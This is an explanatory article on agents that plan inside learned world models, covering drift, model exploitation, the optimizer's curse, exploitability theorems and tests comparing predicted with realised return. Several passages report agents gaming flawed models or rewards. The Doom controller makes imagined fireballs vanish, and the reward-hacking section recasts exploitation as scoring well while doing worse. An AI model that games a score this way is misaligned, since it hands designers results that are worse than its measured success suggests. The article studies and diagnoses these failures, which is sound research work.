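# Agents that plan in learned world models: how imagined futures mislead them and when to return to observation

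## Planning with a learned model: the ideas needed

An agent is a program or robot that chooses a sequence of actions in pursuit of a goal. It can learn what to do by trial and error. It can also use a *world model*, a learned predictor of the state or observation that follows a given action, to compare several courses of action before carrying out any of them. Control engineers have run chemical plants and oil refineries on simple predictive models since the 1980s. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, began using learned models around 1990, and the approach now extends to software agents built on language models.

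A learned world model lets an agent predict the results of actions without trying them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that learning directly in the physical world is slow, can damage things, and often leaves a scene that nobody can reset for another attempt. But no learned model is exact, and an agent that relies on one may carry out a plan that works only in the model.

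### The agent, its reward and its horizon

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across an office building. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and which doors are locked. An *action* is what the robot does in one time step, such as moving one metre. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action from what it knows. Such a problem is called a Markov decision process (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

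The robot gets an *observation*, perhaps a camera image, rather than the state itself. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that an image of a door could match many places in a building, each of which may require a different action. So the agent has to keep an internal estimate of the state, which Murphy describes updating in two steps. The agent first predicts the new state from its last estimate and the action it took, then corrects that prediction with the new observation. If it skips the correction for a while, it relies on predictions alone.

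To compare policies, the agent adds up future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount γ between 0 and 1. The sum is the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher value. The discount also determines roughly how far ahead rewards matter. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 20 steps at γ = 0.95. For a machine that acts ten times a second, 20 steps is two seconds. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, since at γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps carry only about 63% of the total weight.

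Changing the discount factor γ can reverse an agent's decision. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which the right-hand branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its return is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5 but 4.5 at both 0.1 and 0.9. An agent with a very short horizon gives little weight to the gain, and one with a long horizon gives the loss almost full weight. Both take the left branch, while an agent with a horizon in between takes the right.

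### What a world model predicts and how it learns

A world model is a probability distribution p(s′, r | s, a) over the next state s′ and reward r, given the current state s and action a. It is trained on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, and the reward and state that followed. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns high probability to the recorded rewards and next states. If the model outputs a single prediction instead of a distribution, training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the recorded outcome.

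The records need not come from a competent agent, but they must include the actions the agent took. Zhu notes that a predictor trained on plain video averages over whatever the people in the video were doing. Such a model may capture a good deal about how doors swing but be little help in predicting what a particular robot's push will do.

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) distinguishes a world model from other predictors by three properties: its forecasts depend on the action, it can run for many steps on its own output, and something downstream uses the forecasts to make decisions. A *rollout* is a sequence of predicted steps, each computed from the one before it. The *imagined horizon* is the number of steps the agent lets a rollout run. It may differ from the effective horizon, as when a robot imagines only ten steps ahead but rewards 100 steps away still matter.

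One-step training starts every prediction from a real recorded state, but in a rollout each prediction after the first starts from the model's previous output. A good one-step score is therefore weak evidence that the model will be accurate at step fifty.

What the model leaves out matters too. Many world models predict a compressed summary, a *latent state*, because predicting every pixel is wasteful. Murphy warns that a model with limited capacity can use it on the background of an image, where most of the pixels are, and neglect small moving objects that matter for control. A model could neglect the lock on a door for the same reason, since it takes up very few pixels.

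### Planning on the spot and planning in advance

An agent can use its model when it has to choose an action, by running rollouts for several candidate action sequences and acting on the best. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, does this by searching a tree of predicted moves. An agent can also use its model beforehand, to train a policy on imagined experience. The policy then picks actions directly, without simulation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual names for these two approaches, *decision-time planning* and *background planning*.

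Background planning goes back to Dyna, which Sutton introduced in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990). A Dyna agent alternates between real and hypothetical steps. It updates its world model after each real step, and it applies the same learning rule after both kinds, so imagined transitions count as if they had actually occurred (*Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping*, 2012). The rule moves the estimated value of a state towards r + γ × (estimated value of the next state). Estimating one state's value from the estimated value of a later one is called *bootstrapping*, and it means that a wrongly imagined next state distorts the estimated value of the state before it.

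In a companion paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna in a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward at the goal. Without planning, each trip through the maze added one step to the learned route. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the agent had generally found the best path by its fourth trip.

After 1,000 steps, by which time the agents had usually learned the short route well, Sutton blocked it and opened a longer one. One version of Dyna earned almost no more reward in the next 2,000 steps. Two others, which store a value for each state-action pair, found the detour after about 800 steps. Sutton took the results as a sign that planning can work with incomplete and often incorrect models. That is a fair reading, though 800 steps is a lot for a maze of 54 squares.

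In a further test from 1990, a shortcut opened while the old route stayed usable, and only one version of the agent found it. That version added a bonus to each action that grew with the square root of the time since the agent had last tried it in the maze itself, rather than in its model. Checking old knowledge this way slightly reduced the agent's reward while the maze stayed the same.

Dyna learns from both real and imagined experience, but some recent systems improve their policies using only imagined experience. According to Murphy, Dreamer 4 learns its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded *Minecraft* play, and its policy starts out by imitation and then improves entirely inside that model. In decision-time planning, a wrong prediction spoils one choice and the next observation may expose it, whereas in background planning the error enters the policy's parameters and persists after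 the rollout that caused it.

### Open loop, closed loop and model predictive control

A robot acts in *open loop* if it plans its whole route at reception and follows it without looking again, and in *closed loop* if it bases each choice on the latest observation. The *execution horizon* is the number of real actions an agent takes before it uses a new observation to choose again. It ranges from one action in closed loop to the whole plan in open loop.

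*Model predictive control* (MPC) sets the execution horizon to one but plans many steps ahead. In the version Zhu describes, the agent searches for the sequence of H actions whose predicted end state is closest to the goal. It executes only the first action, takes a new observation, discards the rest of the plan and searches again from its current state. Errors in the later steps of each plan do less harm because the agent never executes those steps as planned, but it has to run a new search at every step.

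Murphy heads the topic "Model predictive control (MPC), aka open loop planning". The planning is open loop because each plan is a fixed list of actions, with no room for "if the door is locked, turn left", but the agent acts in a closed loop because it replans after every observation. Replanning corrects the robot's starting point each time, but it does not by itself correct the model. A robot under MPC that has the wrong idea about a distant door will repeat the same mistake at every step until it gets near enough to observe the lock.

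### What several models reveal by disagreeing

A planning agent would benefit from knowing which of its model's predictions to doubt. Some uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and no amount of data removes it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. A single network's output tends not to distinguish the two.

The common remedy is an ensemble. Engineers train the same kind of network several times, from different random starting points and often on different samples of the records, and compare the results. Suppose five networks each predict the probability that a door will open. If staff leave the door unlocked on six days in ten and the robot has tried it hundreds of times, all five give about 0.6. For a door the robot has never tried, they might give 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. The average is again 0.6, but the spread (a standard deviation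 of 0.26) shows that the records are not enough to determine the probability. PETS, a 2018 planning method, uses an ensemble to capture uncertainty in its learned dynamics, as Zidan and colleagues describe, and so does MBPO, a well-known descendant of Dyna.

However, the networks can agree and still be wrong, because they learn from the same records, which have the same gaps. If the door stood open on every day in the records and the caretaker locked it this morning, all five networks will predict with near certainty that it opens, and their predictions will hardly differ. Researchers also disagree about why ensembles help. Murphy cites work arguing that ensembles mainly limit how sharply the agent's value estimates can change from one state to the next, which methods that need less computation also achieve.

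### Language models as world models

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Given an agent's history as text, with alternating observations and actions, it can serve as a policy by predicting the next action or as a world model by predicting the next observation. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reproduces a simple prompt for the second use. The prompt describes the language model as a world model for ScienceWorld, a text-based environment, supplies the history, current observation and action, and requests the resulting observation.

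Developers can also train a model specifically to predict the results of an agent's actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes two models trained on more than ten million recorded trajectories in seven domains, including command-line terminals, web browsers and Android phones. When an agent runs a Python script, the model predicts the full error message, including the out-of-memory failure. When the agent taps "Buy Now", it predicts the checkout screen. The team then used the model as a simulator to train other agents, which is background planning in text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a third approach, which is to write the world model as program code. According to the survey, the practical appeal of all three approaches is that people and programs can read, edit and check the predictions.

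Zhu warns that a model that can continue a sequence plausibly may still predict an action's effects incorrectly, especially when the action is unfamiliar or the interaction is long. A *hallucination* is a prediction that looks plausible but contradicts how the environment behaves. Even real observations may not expose one. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a file but prints nothing informative, so the transcript barely reflects the change.

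During simulation, according to the same paper, predicted observations replace real ones as the history continues. *From Word to World* (2025) marks each predicted state with a prime to distinguish simulated histories from real ones. The transcript a language model reads has no such mark unless an engineer adds one.

### The locked door

The robot now starts at reception. The route through a fire door takes 12 steps, and the door is at the eighth. The route around it takes 30 steps. In the robot's model the door is unlocked, but the real door is locked.

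At γ = 0.99, the model predicts a return of 0.89 for the short way and 0.74 for the long way, so the robot heads for the door. In the real building it walks eight steps, finds the door locked, walks eight steps back and then goes round. That takes 46 steps and gives a return of 0.63, less than the 0.74 it would have got by going round at once. This is *model exploitation*, in which an error in the world model makes the agent prefer a policy that is worse in reality. The term does not imply intent. Merely suspecting that the door might be locked would not have changed the robot's choice, since with these numbers the door is worth trying whenever the chance that it opens exceeds about 43%.

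Suppose the robot acts in open loop and never checks whether the door opened. Its rollout places it in the corridor beyond, so it starts making turns that suit that corridor while it is still on the near side of the door. The growing gap between the predicted sequence of states and the real one is called *drift*. Small errors can also cause drift. If the wheels slip so that each one-metre step covers only 98 centimetres, the robot's position estimate is off by a metre after 50 steps, which may be enough to match a camera image to the wrong door.

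While it was planning, the robot also wrote "door unlocked" in its log. An hour later, while planning the trip back, it found the line and mistook it for an observation. *Self-delusion* is treating one's own action or output as evidence about a hidden fact of the world. The line only recorded the robot's earlier prediction, so the robot counted that prediction twice when it took the line as confirmation.

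Each of these can happen without the others. If a ceiling camera reported the robot's exact position at every step, the drift would end, but the robot would still go to a locked door. A robot on the best possible route can still lose its place through wheel slip. An agent that does no planning and only answers a visitor's question about the door from its log can still delude itself. The remedy for the false note is *re-anchoring*, which means replacing predicted or remembered state with a fresh observation, in this case by having someone or something try the handle.

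In practice, these problems make one another worse. Exploitation leads the robot into parts of the building where it has few records and its step-by-step predictions are poor, so drift grows faster there. Once the robot's estimated position has drifted past the door, it will log "passed through fire door", an entry that reads even more like an observation than the first. The next time the robot plans, its model predicts partly from that log, so the door looks more certain than before and the robot chooses the short route again. If engineers later add the log to the training records, every network in the ensemble learns that the door opens, which reduces the disagreement that might have served as a warning.

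## Why a plan can score well in the model and fail in the world

The robot went to the locked door because its model was wrong about that door. Planning can also go wrong when a model's errors average out to zero. A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and the model is more likely to have overestimated that plan than the others.

### Picking the best of many estimates

Suppose every plan open to the robot is worth 0, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the robot compares 10 plans, the highest estimate is about 1.5 on average. With 100 plans it is about 2.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. The chosen plan is still worth 0, so comparing more plans widens the average gap between its estimated and actual value, even though none of the estimates was biased.

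Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper for analysts who rank options by estimated value. In their simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page, three options are all worth zero, but the highest estimate is 0.85. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states the same result for self-driving cars: a model whose estimates are unbiased for every candidate manoeuvre still overestimates the one the planner selects.

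*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the overestimate as roughly σ√(2 log N) for N candidate plans whose errors are independent and have standard deviation σ. Going from a thousand plans to a million therefore increases it by only about 40%. Only errors that differ between plans affect which one is chosen, so a model that overrates every plan by the same amount leads to the same choice as one that overrates none.

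A wider search can increase disappointment and still improve results. Suppose the plans' true values differ, also with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans then appears to be worth 2.2 but is worth 1.1. With 1,000 plans, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The estimate is twice the true value in both cases, but the wider search more than doubles what the robot gets. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some figures in their own paper, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart.

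In that example the robot could remove the disappointment by halving every estimate, but it would still choose the same plan. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did an overlapping paper a year later. This method uses all the estimates to work out how far to pull each one towards the average.

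Wider search does harm when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose the robot has one familiar route, truly worth 1, whose value the model predicts exactly, and some unfamiliar routes, truly worth 0, whose predicted values have the same random errors as before. Each extra unfamiliar route the robot considers makes its actual result worse on average. It picks the familiar route 71% of the time when there are two unfamiliar routes, 18% of the time when there are ten, and almost never when there are a hundred.

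Learned models often predict well near their training records and badly elsewhere. Qu and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates for planners. A planner that keeps to manoeuvres the records cover can hardly do better than the drivers who produced them, but one that considers other manoeuvres tends to pick those the model overrates most.

### The monsters that stopped firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the video game *Doom*. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved at an average score of 750 over 100 attempts.

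Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. A far smaller network, the controller, chose the moves. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the controller's 1,088 parameters to make the agent survive as long as possible in the imagined game that the second network generated.

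In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing a single fireball in some imagined games. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could move so that it vanished. Neither works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that such policies usually reach states unlike those in the training records, where the predictions are wrong. The controller's inputs also included the predicting network's internal memory, an advantage no human player has, which they compare to seeing inside the game engine.

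*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, classifies this case as an agent exploiting a flawed environment rather than a flawed reward. The reward matched what the researchers wanted, which was for the agent to survive longer.

To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game more random. Their predicting network outputs a mixture of several possible next frames, and the program draws one. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games per temperature. The scores below are averages with standard deviations.

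| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with near-perfect imagined scores did slightly worse than random.

Randomness helped in two ways. At a temperature of 0.1, the program nearly always drew the most likely next frame, which never included a new fireball, so the imagined monsters did not fire whatever the agent did. This was a fault in the simulation more than an exploit, and a higher temperature fixed it by bringing the fireballs back. Randomness also made the tricks unreliable, because a move that extinguishes a fireball only when the network responds in one exact way will often fail if the response varies. The evolutionary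 algorithm was therefore more likely to select controllers that dodge.

Too much randomness made the imagined game too hard to learn from, and the real score fell again at 1.30. Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best setting, because the worst controller had the highest imagined score.

### Why almost any imperfect model gets some rankings wrong

A better model of *Doom* would have had monsters that fire. It would probably still have been exploitable, by the definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

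J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

Trying the locked door and going around it are such a pair, because trying the door scores higher in the model but does worse in reality. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, so a model can be exploitable even if no agent ever encounters the pair.

The paper's main theorem is that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. The exceptions are *equivalent* models, which may get the returns wrong but rank every pair of policies correctly, and *trivial* cases, in which all policies have the same value. The theorem also requires the set of policies to contain an open subset. A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state, and an open subset is a region in which the agent can change those probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the region.

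The proof compares gradients, as in this small example. Suppose the robot takes the lift with probability x and slows down at corners with probability y. In the model, raising x by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the return, and raising y by 0.01 adds 0.01. In the real building, the same changes add 0.01 and 0.02. The model correctly predicts that both changes help. But if the robot raises x by 0.01 and lowers y by 0.01, its predicted return goes up by 0.01 and its real return goes down by 0.01, so the old and new policies are an exploiting pair.

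A gradient is the full list of such sensitivities, and it points in the direction in which the return rises fastest. Wherever the model's gradient and the real gradient point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the return in the model and lowers it in the world. A model can avoid this only if its gradient points in the same direction as the real one at every policy in the region, though their lengths may differ.

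The harder half of the proof shows that a model whose arrows line up must be equivalent. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so arrows that line up throughout a small region line up everywhere. If the policy changes gradually while its real return stays constant, the predicted return also stays constant because the arrows line up. Policies with equal real returns therefore have equal predicted returns, and a higher real return always goes with a higher predicted one, so the model ranks every policy correctly.

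The wrong rankings also occur among good policies that a trained agent might use. Consider all the policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best. Small enough changes to a policy change its return only slightly, so this set contains an open region, and the same argument applies inside it. The theorem also covers policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

The case is different for an agent that chooses from a short list of fixed plans, because a finite list contains no open region. The agent's model may well rank the whole list correctly, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives no general condition that guarantees this.

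### How this relates to reward hacking

In *reward hacking*, an agent scores high on the reward its designers wrote down while doing worse at what they wanted. Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 as a case where two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The 2026 definition replaces the reward functions with transition models. The gradient argument applies to both definitions because it requires only two ways of assigning values to policies.

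We can rewrite any case of model exploitation as reward hacking. To do so, we keep the real dynamics and invent a second reward function that gives points for the states and actions that the worse policy visits more often than the better one does. The worse policy then scores higher under the new reward, as it did in the faulty model.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for pressing a red button and another gives 1 for pressing a blue button, wherever the agent is. The policies "always red" and "always blue" rank in opposite orders under the two functions. But under either function, where a press takes the agent doesn't affect the total reward of these policies, so no error about the dynamics could reverse their ranking.

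Someone building an agent can correct a faulty model with more observations of the environment, but those observations can't correct a reward that specifies the wrong goal.

### What the theorem leaves open

The loss from a wrong ranking may be tiny. In the lift example the robot loses 0.01, and a model with far smaller errors would still count as exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* says that small, rare reversals in ranking are unlikely to matter much for safety in practice, and it derives a bound on their size that tightens as the effective horizon shortens. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and it does not give the probability that a planner's search will reach a harmful pair.

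So calling a learned model "exploitable" does little to distinguish it from others. It is more useful to know how much return an agent loses and whether more optimisation increases the loss, which both require measurements in the real environment.

### Comparing predicted and realised return

The practical test is to log both the return the model predicted and the return the agent then received, for the same policy and starting state. The difference is often called *optimism*. Both returns must be for the same version of the policy, since a policy changes during training, and must use the same discounting and time horizon.

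*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) illustrates the last point. Its predicted returns include an estimate of rewards after the rollout ends, so a plan executed near the end of an episode would look overrated just because the episode stopped. The comparison therefore uses only steps that are at least 299 steps from the end of the episode, which keeps the weight of the missing rewards under 5%.

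Every planner in that experiment overestimated its results by about 2, with little difference between planners. Some overestimation was expected, because the value estimates came from a training method that is deliberately biased upward. A constant gap like this is weak evidence of exploitation. The warning sign is a gap that widens as optimisation proceeds while the real result stops improving.

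In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found this in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot moves towards a goal given as an image. Their planner starts from random action sequences and adjusts them by gradient steps to reduce the predicted distance to the goal. At each of 720 points, they stopped the search at several stages and ran the resulting actions in the simulator, from the same starting state each time. The real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, and optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

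A plan's predicted cost is its real cost minus the optimism, which is the amount by which the model underestimates the real cost. A gradient step can therefore lower the predicted cost by improving the plan or by increasing the optimism. Once the easy improvements run out, most further reductions in predicted cost come from increased optimism.

Liu and colleagues also compared plans from three sources at 300 saved states, with eight plans from each source. The sources were long gradient searches, recorded actions that had started from similar states, and a network trained to suggest actions for a given goal. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the model put the eight plans in the right order, and 0 would mean that its order was no better than chance.

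| Source of the plans | Mean optimism | Rank correlation | Real distance for the plan the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | 17.4 | −0.03 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions | 1.9 | 0.41 | 30.1 |
| Trained proposals | 1.2 | 0.28 | 23.0 |

The same model ranked recorded actions fairly well but was useless at ranking the plans its own search had produced. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) finds that planning gains follow a measure of decision quality more closely than they follow prediction error, and recommends reporting that measure on fixed pools of executed candidates. A fixed pool makes it easier to compare models fairly, but it should include plans from the planner's own search. In this maze, a pool of only recorded actions would have made the model look usable.

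The recorded actions also show that the gap alone is not enough to judge a plan. Their gap was small, but they led to the worst real outcomes because nobody had chosen them for the current goal. A planner that always took familiar but pointless actions would also have a small gap, so the same chart has to show the realised return.

### When more search still helps

Planners still need to search enough to find good plans. Jia and colleagues examined failed planners to see whether the model had caused the failure. For each task, they computed the score the planner would give a known solution. If the known solution scored higher than every plan the planner had tried, the search had missed a good plan. If a failing plan scored at least as high as the known solution, the fault was in the model's scoring.

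On PushT, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the search missed the solution in 17 of 20 failures. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the plans the planner had tried. When Jia and colleagues applied the Metaworld scoring rule to the simulator's actual images, it separated successes from failures well, at 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they applied it to the model's predictions of those images, the figure was only 0.54.

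Making the search four times larger brought the real outcome closer to the goal only where the search had caused the failures, and the improvement was clear for only one of the models. On Metaworld, averaging the 30 most similar action sequences from the demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

The main kind of failure can change when only the model changes. When Jia and colleagues stored the PushT models' numbers at lower precision, the models' predictions got worse and most of the failures became scoring failures. An engineer who has found that more search helps should therefore check whether it still does after compressing or retraining the model.

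*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on PushT in which extra search made the agent fail at tasks it could otherwise complete. Chen replayed the start of 16 runs and varied the number of plan updates at a single decision. The agent succeeded in 9 runs with 4 updates, 8 runs with 8 updates and 7 runs with 12 updates. In one run, the extra updates lowered the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure. Both runs that the extra updates turned into failures used the same scene, one of eight, so the experiment shows that extra search can cause failure but not how often.

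### A planner with a small gap

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, ran the test on their own planner and found little sign of exploitation. Dream-MPC is a form of model predictive control that starts from a few action sequences suggested by a trained policy and improves each one by gradient steps in the model. On Acrobot Swingup, where the planner has to swing a two-link pendulum upright, the predicted and actual returns differed only slightly. Spieler and Behnke averaged the returns over ten test episodes for each of three training runs.

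Dream-MPC suggests that the rollouts were short enough to stay accurate and that replanning at every step made up for some of the errors. The limited search is probably another reason. In this version, Dream-MPC compared five candidates and gave each one gradient step, which took 75 evaluations of the model per decision, while two older planners in the same comparison used 120,000. With so little search, and with candidates that stay close to what the policy would have done anyway, the planner has few chances to exploit an error in the model.

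However, this result comes from one task, Acrobot Swingup, on which the same version of Dream-MPC averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 points. In separate tests with another world model, Spieler and Behnke found that more gradient steps or a longer horizon made performance worse in some environments. They suspect that inaccurate predictions are the cause, especially when rollouts are longer than those used in training.

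Their results on Dog Run, in which a simulated dog with 38 controls has to run, show why a single measurement can mislead. One of the planners they tested overestimated its returns early in training and underestimated them by the end. The average gap must have passed through zero in between, and an engineer who checked only then would have concluded that the estimates were accurate. Errors can also cancel across episodes, so it is worth logging the size of the gap in each episode as well as the average. On Dog Run, episodes with larger value errors also tended to have lower returns, whichever planner chose the actions.

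## Measuring how far imagined rollouts drift from reality

A gap between predicted and realised return shows that a model is wrong, but finding the error requires comparing predicted states with real ones. The usual one-step test checks single predictions from recorded states, so it misses the errors that build up when a rollout feeds the model's predictions back in as inputs.

### How a small error grows

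Suppose the model and the real environment start in the same state and receive the same actions. Let e_k be the distance between the predicted state and the real one after k steps. Each further step changes this distance in two ways. The model makes a fresh error of at most ε, and the step stretches or shrinks the error already there. If two states a distance d apart are at most L × d apart one step later, then L is the *growth factor* (mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant), and

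e_{k+1} ≤ L·e_k + ε.

Since e₀ = 0, the error is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. After k steps the sum is

e_k ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) = ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply kε when L = 1. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the same short derivation. *SJEPA* (2026) adds a term L^k·e₀ for a rollout that starts from a slightly wrong state, as a robot's usually does. With ε = 0.01 and a correct start, the bound comes to:

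| Growth factor L | After 1 step | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 11.6 |

A one-step test could give all three models the same score. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it starts has a growth factor below 1, and a ball balanced on a ridge has one above 1. The delivery robot's wheel slip falls between these two cases. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), factors above 1 are normal in chaotic systems and in robot tasks with a lot of contact between objects.

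The formula gives an upper bound, and actual errors may partly cancel. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version for environments with randomness and shows that the bound is tight when the model is linear and deterministic. If the model's one-step error is at most ε everywhere, the bound holds with the smaller of the model's and the environment's growth factors.

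Their proof also helps explain why a one-step test is not enough. If the proof uses the model's growth factor, ε only has to cover errors made from real states. The test measures those errors, but not how strongly the model magnifies a wrong input. If the proof uses the environment's growth factor, ε has to cover errors made from *predicted* states, which the test does not measure and which may be unlike any state in the records.

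*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of model by giving each one ten real steps of various simulated tasks and having it predict the next 90. One of them, MoSim, computes each state from only the previous one. Its error started low but grew exponentially as the rollout lengthened. On a task with a spinning object, error went down later in the rollout, probably because the object came to rest. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) compared how the system, the data and the training method affect prediction error, using simulated and real data. The system's dynamics had the strongest effect on the size and shape of the error.

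A model can avoid using its own outputs as inputs by directly predicting the state K steps ahead. *Beyond Myopic World Models* favours this approach for long horizons but concedes that the combined effect of 50 actions is harder to learn than the effect of one.

### Running the test

A better test uses stretches of recorded experience that were not used to train the model. The engineer starts the model at the first real state of a stretch, feeds it the recorded actions and lets it run on its own predictions. The engineer then plots the distance between the predicted and real states at several depths, such as 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps. A roughly straight line suggests a growth factor near 1, and a line that bends upward suggests a larger one. Imagined rollouts are useful only up to the depth at which the error becomes intolerable.

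Researchers use the term "teacher-forced" for two different tests, so published figures need to be read with some care. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) uses it for ten-step rollouts in which the model receives the real actions but its own predicted states. Elsewhere it usually means that the model receives a real state at every step, which is the same as the one-step test.

The errors also need a baseline. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, compare each imagined video with one that repeats the last real frame. A model that does no better than this baseline has predicted nothing useful about the motion, however sharp its images are.

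Randomness in the environment can make a perfect model look inaccurate. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) gives the example of a fair coin that is flipped once and left where it lands. In half of all rollouts, a perfect model's coin lands differently from the real one and disagrees with it at every later step. In such cases the engineer has to compare frequencies over many rollouts, here the share of heads, instead of comparing one imagined future with one real one.

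The engineer should then repeat the test with actions from the agent's current policy, executed in the real environment or a trusted simulator. Recorded actions test the model only in situations that earlier policies reached, which is why they made the model look better than it was in the four-legged robot's maze. Wang and colleagues cite a similar finding about MuZero, whose learned model was accurate on the trajectories it trained on but generalised poorly to unseen policies. The engineer should also repeat this test during training.

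### Which errors matter

This still leaves open which quantity the distance should measure. A delivery robot's model might mispredict the posters on every wall and still produce perfect routes, but one wrong prediction about a lock could send the robot to a locked door, even if the model predicted every poster correctly.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) made this idea precise. For a policy and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the *Bellman update* of a state is the expected value of r + γv(s′), the same target as in Dyna's learning rule. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for all of them. A model can then confuse two corridors without harm if both are equally far from the recipient, because v is the same in each. Grimm argues that a model with limited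 capacity should use it for predictions that affect value, and attributes the success of MuZero and several other planners to this principle. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that classical training does not take into account what the model will be used for.

The equivalence holds only for the chosen policies and value functions. If the robot must next deliver to the room with the red poster, a model that ignores posters is no longer good enough.

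Wang and colleagues tested how much it matters which variables a model gets wrong. In their 8-by-8 grid, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Of the twelve variables that describe the state, six are relevant to the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key, and six describe distractions, such as an object that moves at random. The researchers built 48 artificial models by adding noise to the true dynamics, with the noise set separately for relevant and irrelevant variables, and trained seven more from data.

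Two of the artificial models had almost the same total error over ten steps, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with noise only in the distractions reached the goal in 97% of episodes, as often as a perfect model did. The other had most of its noise in the relevant variables and succeeded in 37%. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the relevant variables. Relevance also changed with the task. When a colour that had been a distraction began to show which of two goals was safe, the success rate of a model with noise in that colour fell from 97% to 82%.

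The design explains part of this result. The planner read only the six relevant variables and looked up the exact value of each predicted state, so errors in the distractions could not affect it. They could affect a planner that works from camera images. Neither measure ranked the seven trained models correctly. If anything, models with larger errors did slightly better, though seven models are too few to conclude much.

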